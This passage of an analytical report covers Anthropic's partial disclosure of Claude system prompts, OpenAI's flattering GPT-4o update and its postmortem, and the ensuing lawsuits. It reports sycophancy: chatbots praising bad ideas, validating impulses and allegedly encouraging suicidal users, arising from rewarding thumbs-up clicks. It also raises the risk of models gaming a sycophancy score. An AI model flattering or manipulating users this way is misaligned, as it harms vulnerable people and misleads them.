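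A more serious deletion concerns dependence. The Fable 5 prompt, which appears in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), said that Claude does not want to foster over-reliance on itself. It also said that Claude should never ask people to keep talking or thank them merely for reaching out. The Fable 5.1 prompt omits these lines. Breunig found the same deletion in a fuller, unofficial copy of the prompt, which makes it less likely that Anthropic had moved them elsewhere. He suggested that the rule might have made Claude end conversations too abruptly or, in the worst case, that it had reduced use of the product. Anthropic kept a related rule that Claude does not ask users to stay once they are ready to leave. The deletion therefore mostly affects people who want to go on talking, who may be the ones most at risk of dependence. Critics can date the change exactly, but they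 can only guess at the motive because Anthropic published no reason for it.

A deletion from a published prompt also does not necessarily mean that Anthropic has withdrawn the instruction. The Fable 5 prompt allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after a single warning, and the published Fable 5.1 prompt does not mention this power. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about it, its reply described a procedure for ending conversations. According to the reply, the rules were in a separate block that the app adds after the core prompt. Models' descriptions of their own instructions are unreliable, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it publishes only one version.

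### The longer prompts

Willison's main complaint about the Claude 4 prompts was that Anthropic had left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. The search instructions alone came to 6,471 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), or roughly 26,000 characters at about four characters per token. That is more than the entire prompt Anthropic published for Fable 5 a year later. In April 2026 Willison listed 23 tools in the Claude app, including tools for searching the web, running code, and showing maps and recipes. Anthropic does not publish the descriptions of any of them.

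Outsiders have posted what they say are the full prompts. The Fable 5 prompt, from June 2026, has about 120,000 characters, and the Opus 5 prompt, from July, has about 200,000. The versions Anthropic published have about 22,000 characters each, which is 18 percent of the full length for Fable 5 and 11 percent for Opus 5. If the posted texts are genuine, nearly all the growth between the two prompts is in text that Anthropic did not publish.

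It is unclear how complete the copies are. Sankrityayan (2026), in *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt*, counts 3,826 lines in the Fable 5 text, while alphasignalai, in *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*, counts 1,585. The difference may come only from line breaks. Anthropic says it uses other versions, which makes long prompts plausible but does not show that any particular copy is authentic.

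As in the pairs that Patsakis and colleagues compared, most of the extra text is about tools. Sankrityayan's outline of the Fable 5 text has one large section of behavioral rules, which overlaps with the published prompt, followed by blocks on memory, tools, file creation, search and connections to other services. An exact percentage is hard to give for either text because the tool blocks also contain behavioral rules, such as the ban on admitting copyright infringement, which was in the instructions for a search engine.

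Some of the omissions are harmless. Diffchecker's *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff* shows side by side the texts posted for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which include a rule that Claude must search the web before answering any factual question about the present-day world, however confident it is. That rule would make no sense in the published version, which is for chats without web search.

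The rules on memory matter more. Claude can store facts about a user and draw on them in later conversations. According to Breunig, the fuller Fable 5.1 text classes income, debts and credit scores as sensitive, but now lets Claude store the amount of someone's rent or mortgage. Users might well dispute these privacy decisions if they knew about them. Sankrityayan reports that Claude is not to use phrases such as "based on your data", so that its memory feels like a colleague's recollection. This probably makes conversation more natural, but it also makes it harder for users to notice when an old note has influenced an answer, and so harder to object. The gap between the published and fuller texts is mostly technical by volume, but it includes several of the rules that users would have most reason to challenge.

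### Whether criticism has changed a line

There is no documented case of Anthropic changing a published line because someone criticized it. Several changes resemble responses to such criticism. Fable 5.1's prompt loosened the rule on bullet points six days before Breunig published his view that the old rule was partly to blame for Fable 5's cramped prose, which he likened to bulleted lists without the bullets. The line about "honestly" addresses a common complaint about how Claude talks, rather than about what Anthropic had written. The publishers' lawsuit was about training data rather than the prompts.

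The best candidate for a change prompted by outside criticism is in what Anthropic says about its disclosure. Willison had complained since May 2025 that the published prompts were incomplete, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, repeated his point in its survey, citing his post. Anthropic now states on the index page that other versions of the prompts exist and that it does not publish them. Another, apparently older, version of the page, *System prompts*, has no such statement. The addition makes the disclosure more honest, but Anthropic still does not publish the missing text and did not say what prompted the change.

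Anthropic publishes its system prompts but provides no way to contest them. The documentation pages ask whether the page was helpful, and Claude may point users who dislike an answer to a thumbs-down button, but Anthropic does not commit to replying to either kind of feedback. In practice, critics have to write publicly about a line in a prompt and wait to see whether the next version is different.

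### Attackers and competitors

One of the two common arguments for keeping prompts secret is security: malicious users who can read the rules may find ways around them, as SiliconANGLE wrote in August 2024. Anthropic accepts a version of this argument. In the Fable 5 prompt, it tells Claude to state the principle when refusing a request for child-safety reasons, but not to explain which details led to the refusal, because "narrating the boundary teaches how to reframe around it".

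Willison replies that "you can't stop a system prompt from leaking". If he is right, secrecy does little to stop attackers and mostly deprives everyone else of an authentic copy. Publication still carries some risk, because an official text spares attackers the work of finding out whether a leak is genuine. But leaks undermine Anthropic's compromise of publishing the core and withholding the rest, because copies of the rest are circulating anyway.

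A better reply is that the most important safeguards are not in the prompt. Fable 5 has separate classifiers that detect risky questions about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity and send them to a less capable model. Reading the prompt does not disable these classifiers. This is less reassuring for self-harm, where Anthropic relied on the prompt itself to correct the model. There is also an argument from principle that the public has a claim to the text even if publishing it carries some risk. Igor Babuschkin of xAI, which publishes prompts for Grok, wrote in a since-deleted post, preserved in Willison's *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, that users should be able to see what the company asks its model to do.

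Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* calls a system prompt part of a product's "secret sauce", which is the commercial argument for keeping it private. This argument is weak for the core prompt, because much of it corrects the tendencies of one particular model. Breunig reports that instructions written for older Claude models gave poor results on Fable 5 and Opus 5, and that Anthropic advised people to simplify or delete them. If Anthropic's customers could not reuse their instructions from one Claude model to the next, a rival with a different model would gain little by copying Anthropic's. The argument is stronger for the tool descriptions, which record how a product works, but Anthropic has not given it as the reason for withholding them.

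Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute compared in late 2025, only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their main chatbots. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers published none. Anthropic has kept up the practice for more than two years, which suggests that it finds the drawbacks acceptable.

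## OpenAI's postmortem on the flattering GPT-4o update, April and May 2025

OpenAI was one of the companies in that comparison that published no prompts for their main chatbots. In the spring of 2025, however, it publicly described how it trains the model behind ChatGPT and decides whether a new version is ready for release, which no prompt would reveal.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* covered it in three sentences, which mentioned memory, science problems and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality, but he soon conceded that it "glazes too much", slang for overpraising, as The Decoder reported.

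Users found that ChatGPT now praised almost anything. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a user who asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Willison (2025) cites a Reddit user whose plan to sell excrement on a stick ChatGPT had called genius. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

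OpenAI monitored the new version for two days. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It switched free users back before paying users (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI published a short explanation on Tuesday, April 29, and a much longer one on Friday, May 2.

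### The thin first post and the wrong suspect

OpenAI's short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave one cause for the flattery. The company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The post did not explain how OpenAI had used that feedback in training, what tests the update had passed, or why the company had approved it.

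Willison called the post "relatively thin", although he thought it notable that OpenAI had published one at all. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user's thread on OpenAI's forum, complained that OpenAI's post "sidesteps the core concern". The user suspected that OpenAI had trained the model to flatter people so they would stay longer and eventually pay. OpenAI's post could not resolve this suspicion because it left out the decision to launch.

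Meanwhile, outsiders looked for the cause in the system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, encouraged this by writing that the company launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Willison asked whether anyone had copies from before and after the fix, and a well-known jailbreaker, someone who tricks chatbots into breaking their rules, supplied both. The older prompt instructed ChatGPT to "try to match the user's vibe", while the newer one instructed it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". In an update to *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison (2025) added that OpenAI had confirmed that the line about the user's vibe did not cause the problem. Other observers reported that the line was much older than the flattery.

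The newsletter Interconnects pointed out that OpenAI had released new model weights as well as a new prompt. The leaked prompts, if genuine, recorded a real change, but the relevant change was in the training, which outsiders had no comparable way to examine. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) made the general point that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than changes in post-training do. A system card is a document that OpenAI publishes with major releases to describe a model's tests and risks.

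### How a new signal can favor flattery

OpenAI's long post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, gave the missing account of training. OpenAI had made five major updates to ChatGPT's GPT-4o since May 2024. For each one, it tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in a single model.

After fine-tuning the model on good responses, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which it rates the model's own answers with several reward signals and trains the model to favor the highly rated ones. These signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals.

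The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept the model from flattering people too much.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user shares a weak short story and asks whether it is ready to send to publishers. The frank answer lists its faults, and the flattering answer calls it brilliant. Suppose the primary signal $P$ gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal $T$ gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$, the total reward is

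$$R = (1-w)P + wT.$$

| Weight of the thumbs signal (invented) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The ranking flips once $w$ passes 0.375. Both signals still give each answer the same score as before, but training now pushes the model toward flattery on every prompt with scores like these.

With the same numbers, testing each change separately could miss the problem. Suppose one team proposes a thumbs signal with a weight of 0.3, and another team proposes a different signal of the same weight that scores the two answers identically. The frank answer wins under either proposal alone. With both, the primary signal's weight drops to 0.4 and the flattering answer narrowly wins. OpenAI suspected an interaction of this general kind, since each of its changes "had looked beneficial individually".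 The second signal here is only an illustration, because OpenAI did not say that its other changes, which concerned memory and fresher data, worked through reward signals.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would tend to favor flattery because the person rating the response also wrote the story. Interconnects argued that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, especially when that person is the user. The user also rates the response within seconds, long before any publisher has rejected the story, which may be what the first post meant by its vague phrase about short-term feedback.

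OpenAI called this its "early assessment". It added that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not publish the weights or any reward scores. The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the thumbs signal and compare the two versions, but OpenAI reported no such experiment. Its GPT-5 system card, published three months later, described the remedies but added nothing about the cause.

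The two posts also leave it unclear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback was. The first describes this feedback as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models, but the second says the update "introduced" it as an additional reward signal. Willison (2025) was surprised that this was apparently the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the clicks for a couple of years. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks differently.

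### Why the update passed review

Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, "generally looked good", including those on behavior. In the A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like the update. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users rather than flattery in response to ordinary requests, such as a request for an opinion on a short story.

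Expert staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some reported that it felt slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec explicitly discouraged the behavior. OpenAI conceded that it had broken its own rules, which critics of a company usually have to prove.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against the concerns of a few testers. It launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison was delighted with the second post and compared it to a good postmortem on a service outage. He thought the biggest mistake was trusting the test results over the testers' concerns. Attorneys general and plaintiffs later quoted OpenAI's admissions, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*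 drew on them for policymakers.

The post also shows a problem with the A/B tests that OpenAI did not spell out. The company had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up clicks, then used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one of the measures in the tests. A model that had learned to flatter would probably do well on such a test, so the favorable result was weak evidence that the update was good for users.

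### What employees told The New York Times

Outsiders could not inspect the training, but the reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Their account supports the outline of the postmortem. Staff who investigated the update, which the company called HH internally, found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

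The article adds a result that the postmortem omitted. According to four employees, people who tried HH were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The return rate had by then become an important measure for the product team. The postmortem lists "usage patterns" among the things that A/B tests track, but it says only that the testers seemed to like the model. The forum user's suspicion was therefore partly right, because a commercially valuable measure favored the flattering version, but this is not evidence that OpenAI set out to make the model flatter people.

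The two accounts are harder to reconcile on what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users with over-the-top language and, according to three employees, set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's statement might still be literally true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but it makes the warning sound much vaguer than the employees described.

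The rollback was also less complete than it sounded. OpenAI told users they were back on an earlier version "with more balanced responses". That version, GG, dated from late March, and Altman had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. The trade-off was defensible, but users could not object to it because neither post mentioned it.

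### Testing for sycophancy after May 2025

OpenAI said in the long post that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to formally approve each model's behavior before launch, give hands-on testing more weight, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It said it would check more thoroughly whether models followed the Model Spec and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early in an "alpha" phase. It would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Outsiders can't tell how much managers now listen to uneasy testers, but OpenAI's later publications give some evidence on the other promises.

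The promise about sycophancy tests was the first to produce results. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored how sycophantic the model's responses were in realistic conversations and used the score as a reward signal, so that training now pushed against flattery directly. It then published results from a fixed set of test messages, on a scale where lower is better:

| Model | Sycophancy score |
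|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

In an early test on real traffic, sycophantic answers from the fast model were 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75 percent less common among paying users. These are large improvements, but the OpenAI card does not explain what a score of 0.145 means in practice, or whether OpenAI used the same scoring method in both training and testing. If it did, the model may partly have learned to produce answers that score well, much as its predecessor had learned to produce answers that users clicked to approve. The baseline was also GPT-4o as it stood in the summer, so there is still no published score for the version OpenAI withdrew in April.

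OpenAI has since stopped reporting on sycophancy for some of its most widely used models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May for what was then ChatGPT's default model, has no section on it. Neither does *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), the card for the models that replaced it in August. Both cards instead report on emotional reliance, for which OpenAI created a set of tests in October 2025 (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*). GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.963 out of 1 on a version of the emotional reliance test that uses simulated conversations, compared with 0.995 for its predecessor. OpenAI said the drop was not statistically significant.

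Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy but is a different fault. A chatbot can praise a bad business plan without encouraging anyone to depend on it for companionship. OpenAI may well still test for sycophancy internally, but the public can no longer track the 2025 scores from one default model to the next.

Other tests have become more realistic. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI took anonymized conversations with an older model, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and used automatic labels to estimate how often it would misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the method as experimental and applies it to prohibited content and deception. The method would also work for flattery, because it starts from ordinary conversations rather than attempts to make the model fail. OpenAI also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners,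 which resembles the promised alpha phase, except that these were partners rather than ordinary users who volunteered.

### Blocking a launch

OpenAI's most demanding promise was to block launches over bad behavior "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The first relevant case came weeks later, in June 2025, when the company withdrew a version of its o4-mini model. Its automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content less than a week after release. The detection was quick, but OpenAI had again rolled back a model instead of blocking its launch.

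A closer test came in August 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new ChatGPT models. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9 percent of its replies failed to comply with OpenAI's policy, three times the 3.3 percent for the model it replaced. OpenAI called the difference statistically significant but released the model anyway, because it had seen no increase in bad responses during online experiments. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the offline and online results differed, as it had in almost the same words in the May card for GPT-5.5 Instant.

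OpenAI has good arguments in its favor. It makes these tests deliberately hard and runs them without ChatGPT's extra safeguards, so real users would see far fewer failures. The June version used for comparison also scored unusually well; the two versions before it scored about 84 and 85 percent. And the 2025 promise gave hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as examples, not self-harm, which OpenAI already tested for separately. Still, OpenAI had again launched a model after giving encouraging results from live users more weight than a warning from another test. The 2025 warning came from a few people's impressions, but in 2026 OpenAI had measured a decline. The decision is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the promise, though readers know about it only because OpenAI published the unfavorable number.

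By September 2026, OpenAI had adopted a stricter rule for a different danger, which was that its Astra models can find and exploit security flaws without a person guiding each step. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking alignment evaluations" that OpenAI runs before its staff can widely use the models as coding agents.

### Release notes and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI's release notes have improved since August 2024, when the company wrote in an entry on GPT-4o that it would like to tell users exactly how the model's responses had changed but was still researching how to do so. In June 2025, a month after the postmortem, OpenAI listed known limitations in the entries for a new voice mode and the o3-pro model, as it had promised. No entry from January to August 2026 lists known limitations, although OpenAI reports some weaknesses in the system cards.

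The notes can also be late. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem in two settings, and by mistake in a third. It explained this 25 days later, in an entry dated February 4. An entry from January 22 announces a new system prompt intended to make another version of GPT-5.2 "more conversational", but includes neither the old prompt nor the new one. Users can learn that the personality has changed, but they still need a leaked copy of the prompt to dispute the instruction behind the change.

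OpenAI also made promises in its short post of April 29, and it has kept at least one. Users can now choose among several personalities and adjust how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. This lets people reduce flattery, but also ask for more warmth, which many wanted.

GPT-4o's later history shows how strong that preference was. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, and restored it for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, but kept it available to developers through the API. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered what its admirers had missed. OpenAI also said that praise for GPT-4o's "conversational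 style and warmth" had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The announcement did not mention sycophancy, so the retirement was not a belated admission that the model was unsafe.

The commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that his message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

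It is unclear how sycophantic ChatGPT is now. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users found it as bad as ever. The reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise, but they are too few to settle the question. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a study by Stanford researchers of how the known weaknesses of language models had changed over the years. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown worse. That finding concerns language models in general, so it doesn't settle the question for ChatGPT either. OpenAI could provide better evidence by running its 2025 sycophancy test on the current default models and publishing the scores.

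## How attorneys general and plaintiffs used OpenAI's own words

On July 30, 2025, three months after the flattering update, Georgetown Law published a short brief about it for policymakers and enforcement agencies. Four former senior technologists from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department wrote it. The first two agencies routinely compare companies' promises with their conduct, and the brief does the same with OpenAI. It sets the Model Spec's instruction "don't be sycophantic" and a public commitment to "rigorous measurement" beside the postmortem, in which OpenAI admitted that it had no launch test for sycophancy and had released the update despite its testers' unease.

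The brief is weaker on causes. It cites an OpenAI employee's remark about a faulty system message, although OpenAI had since ruled out the suspect line in that message as the cause. It also lists departures from OpenAI's safety teams and cuts to testing time in the year before the update, but doesn't show that a larger team or a longer test would have caught the problem.

The brief's list of open questions has held up better. It covered who had approved the update, what internal documents showed about the risk, how the update had scored on OpenAI's own measures, who had verified the fixes, and how OpenAI had notified the users who received the bad answers. Anyone could read OpenAI's posts, but a person whom ChatGPT had praised for stopping their medication might never have seen them. OpenAI published its first sycophancy scores a week after the brief, which partly answered the question about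 measures, though not for the April version.

### The letter to 13 companies

Forty-two attorneys general, including a few from territories and the District of Columbia, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and eight other companies on December 9, 2025, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Massachusetts and West Virginia led the group, which did not include California.

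The letter's first footnote defines sycophancy in wording that comes from two sources it doesn't cite. The first half, about a model that pursues human approval and exploits "quirks in the human evaluators", matches the Georgetown brief almost word for word. The second half, "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions", is from OpenAI's postmortem of May 2. Footnotes 40 and 41 do cite the postmortem, for the claims that rewarding thumbs-up clicks can make a model sycophantic and that "GenAI developers admit" this raises safety concerns. The attorneys general cite no developer there except OpenAI, so they present one company's admission as an admission by the whole industry.

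In their letter, the attorneys general also repeated OpenAI's excuse by ending their definition of sycophancy with the postmortem's phrase "in ways that were not intended". This wording presents sycophancy as an accident of training, which is hard to reconcile with later lawsuits, including some by the same states, that allege OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose.

The rest of the footnotes are less carefully sourced. The letter quotes seven alarming chatbot replies, and the notes for the first two cite a general article on the future of AI and a Harvard Gazette story from 2020, neither of which could be the source. The link to the first article still has a tag indicating that someone reached it through ChatGPT.

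The letter makes 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by January 16, 2026. Several correspond to Georgetown's questions:

- Companies should name the executives responsible for sycophancy and for product releases.
- They should submit to independent audits that state and federal regulators can review, and let outside researchers test models before release and publish without permission.
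- They should log incidents publicly and publish a timeline for responding to them, for example within 24 hours for high-risk outputs.
- After an incident, they should publish the specific changes they made to training data, fine-tuning and tests.
- They should directly notify users who were exposed to harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs.

The demand for specific changes goes well beyond OpenAI's May 2025 postmortem, which gave neither the weights of the company's reward signals nor the changes to them. Notifying users directly would be harder, because a company would first have to search private conversations for flattery and decide which of it was harmful.

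The letter warned that failure to adopt safeguards "may violate our respective laws", such as those on deceptive practices, defective products and children's privacy, but ignoring the letter would not itself have broken any law. It asked companies to reply by email to four state lawyers and made no provision for publishing the replies. It is unclear which companies agreed to which demands.

Six months later, the states turned to a subpoena, which compels an answer. New York's attorney general served it on OpenAI on June 12, 2026, on behalf of a coalition of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). The subpoena demands records on advertising, health data, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, and sycophancy. Those records could answer the questions about approval and internal warnings that the postmortem left open, but the public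 will see them only if they come out in a lawsuit or settlement.

### Dated rules in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his family.

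The amended complaint, Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, makes unusually detailed use of OpenAI's published behavior rules. It compares three versions:

| Version | What the family's lawyers quote on self-harm |
|---|---|
| Guidelines, July 2022 | Self-harm content is "inappropriate", and the assistant should refuse with words such as "I can't answer that" |
| Model Spec, May 8, 2024 | The assistant should help users "feel heard and understood", offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation" |
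| Model Spec, February 12, 2025 | Self-harm is absent from the list of disallowed content and appears under "take extra care in risky situations" |

The second version came out five days before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and the third two months before Adam's death. The lawyers argue that OpenAI dropped a clear rule in order to keep people talking, while still requiring flat refusals for copyrighted material. Without dated public versions, the family could hardly have made this argument before getting documents from OpenAI.

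The quoted texts support a narrower claim than the lawyers make. The lawyers write that the 2022 rule barred "any discussion of suicide or self-harm", but the text covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" acts of self-harm. A teenager who says he feels hopeless is not obviously asking for that. The 2022 text also uses "you" for someone other than "the Assistant", so it reads like guidance for people preparing training examples. Neither that text nor the Model Spec directly controlled the software, although the lawyers write in the complaint that OpenAI "reprogrammed" ChatGPT with the Model Spec. The family still has to show that the new wording changed the training, and that the training changed the answers.

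In the complaint, the lawyers argue that ChatGPT followed the 2025 spec's steps exactly (acknowledge the feeling, reassure, keep talking) when it allegedly validated Adam's wish to die. But under the same spec, as they quote it, the assistant must not "encourage or enable self-harm" and should avoid "normalizing harmful behavior", so the alleged reply broke those rules. This suggests a different case against OpenAI, in which the written rules were tolerable but the company sold a model that did not follow them. The lawyers answer that the order never to leave the conversation undercut the protective rules, which is possible, but a reader cannot settle it from the text.

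The complaint also draws on OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5. According to the lawyers, GPT-4o had scored 100 percent on a single-question test of self-harm instructions, but only 73.5 percent on a newer test that used multi-turn conversations. The complaint also cites a blog post of August 26, the day the family sued, in which OpenAI wrote that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". This admission fits Adam's months of use much better than anything OpenAI wrote about the April update. However, OpenAI did not say in the post when it had learned of the problem, and a claim that the company hid it before April depends on that date. The lawyers also use the post inconsistently, first treating it as a confession and later calling the talk of degradation "a distraction" from the abandoned refusal rule.

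### The timing problem in *Carrier v. OpenAI*

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide on July 2, 2025. Her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued in San Francisco in June 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* in the case alleges that GPT-4o presented itself as a companion, agreed with Alice when she rejected crisis lines, and repeatedly invited her to keep talking. It acknowledges that ChatGPT also gave her a crisis number and told her to reach out to someone.

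Paragraph 92 of the complaint alleges that OpenAI "knew exactly what it was doing", then quotes the company's short post of April 29, 2025. In that post, OpenAI conceded that it had not fully allowed for changes in how people use ChatGPT, and that GPT-4o therefore gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The quotation is accurate, but it proves less than it is used to support. OpenAI was describing the update it had just removed, whereas the complaint applies the sentence to GPT-4o in general. The concession also conflicts with the allegation, because by its own account OpenAI had failed to anticipate the problem. The sentence is an admission of carelessness at most, and the family would need other evidence to show intent.

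The dates also weaken the link. Paragraphs 41 to 44 describe the April update as the point when ChatGPT's answers became more servile, and give one example. On April 21, Alice wrote that her girlfriend's mother was angry with her, and ChatGPT took Alice's side. But OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, and Alice died about nine weeks after OpenAI finished withdrawing it. The update may have deepened her attachment in the few days she could have used it, but it did not produce the example or the final conversations.

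The April 21 exchange supports a better argument. If ChatGPT was already flattering Alice before the update, the fault predated the update, and the rollback would not have fixed it, because it only restored the version from late March. The GPT-5 system card also supports this argument, because the GPT-4o that scored so much worse than GPT-5 on sycophancy dated from the summer of 2025. That model was much closer to the one Alice was using in July than the version OpenAI had apologized for in April was.

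Lawyers also quote the same April sentence in other cases where the harm came before the update. Adam Raine died 13 days before it, yet his parents' lawyers quote the sentence as an admission about the product he used. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* for Michael Lines, a California man who survived a suicide attempt on March 28, 2025, uses it the same way. His lawyers allege that ChatGPT had been confirming his religious delusions since early March, so even the late-March version came too late to explain how they developed.

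### OpenAI's answers and the state lawsuits

OpenAI responded publicly to the Raine family in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). The company expressed sympathy and wrote that the original complaint had included "selective portions" of Adam's chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal and said that its response included "difficult facts" about his mental health and circumstances. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. The post does not discuss the three versions of the behavior rules. OpenAI's objection about context is still reasonable, because neither side's excerpts can show how ChatGPT usually responded over thousands of messages.

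In a Florida federal case over a mass shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The Carrier lawyers quote a section of California's Civil Code that they read as barring developers from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. If they are right, plaintiffs in California don't have to rebut that defense, but they still have to prove that a defect or a missing warning contributed to the death.

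No jury had decided the coordinated California cases by December 2026. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 of them and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. The group has kept growing, and Tech Justice Law and its partners expected the four suits they filed on October 14 to join it. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

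State governments are now suing as well. Florida sued first, in June 2026, and quoted the same April sentence about GPT-4o in its complaint, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Eight more states sued on October 14. Five of them (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana and West Virginia) had signed the 2025 letter, while Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska had not. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to build dependence. California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and calling it a public nuisance (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)).

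OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect", in a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI also asked for industry-wide policies.

In these deception suits, the alleged wrong is OpenAI's safety promises themselves, and the state has to show that they were misleading, whereas a grieving family has to connect a sentence in a blog post to one person's death. The postmortem is useful evidence for the state because in it OpenAI describes how its testing fell short of its own published rules. The timing problems in *Raine* and *Carrier* matter much less when the question is whether the public was accurately informed.

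### What a court can do with a blog post

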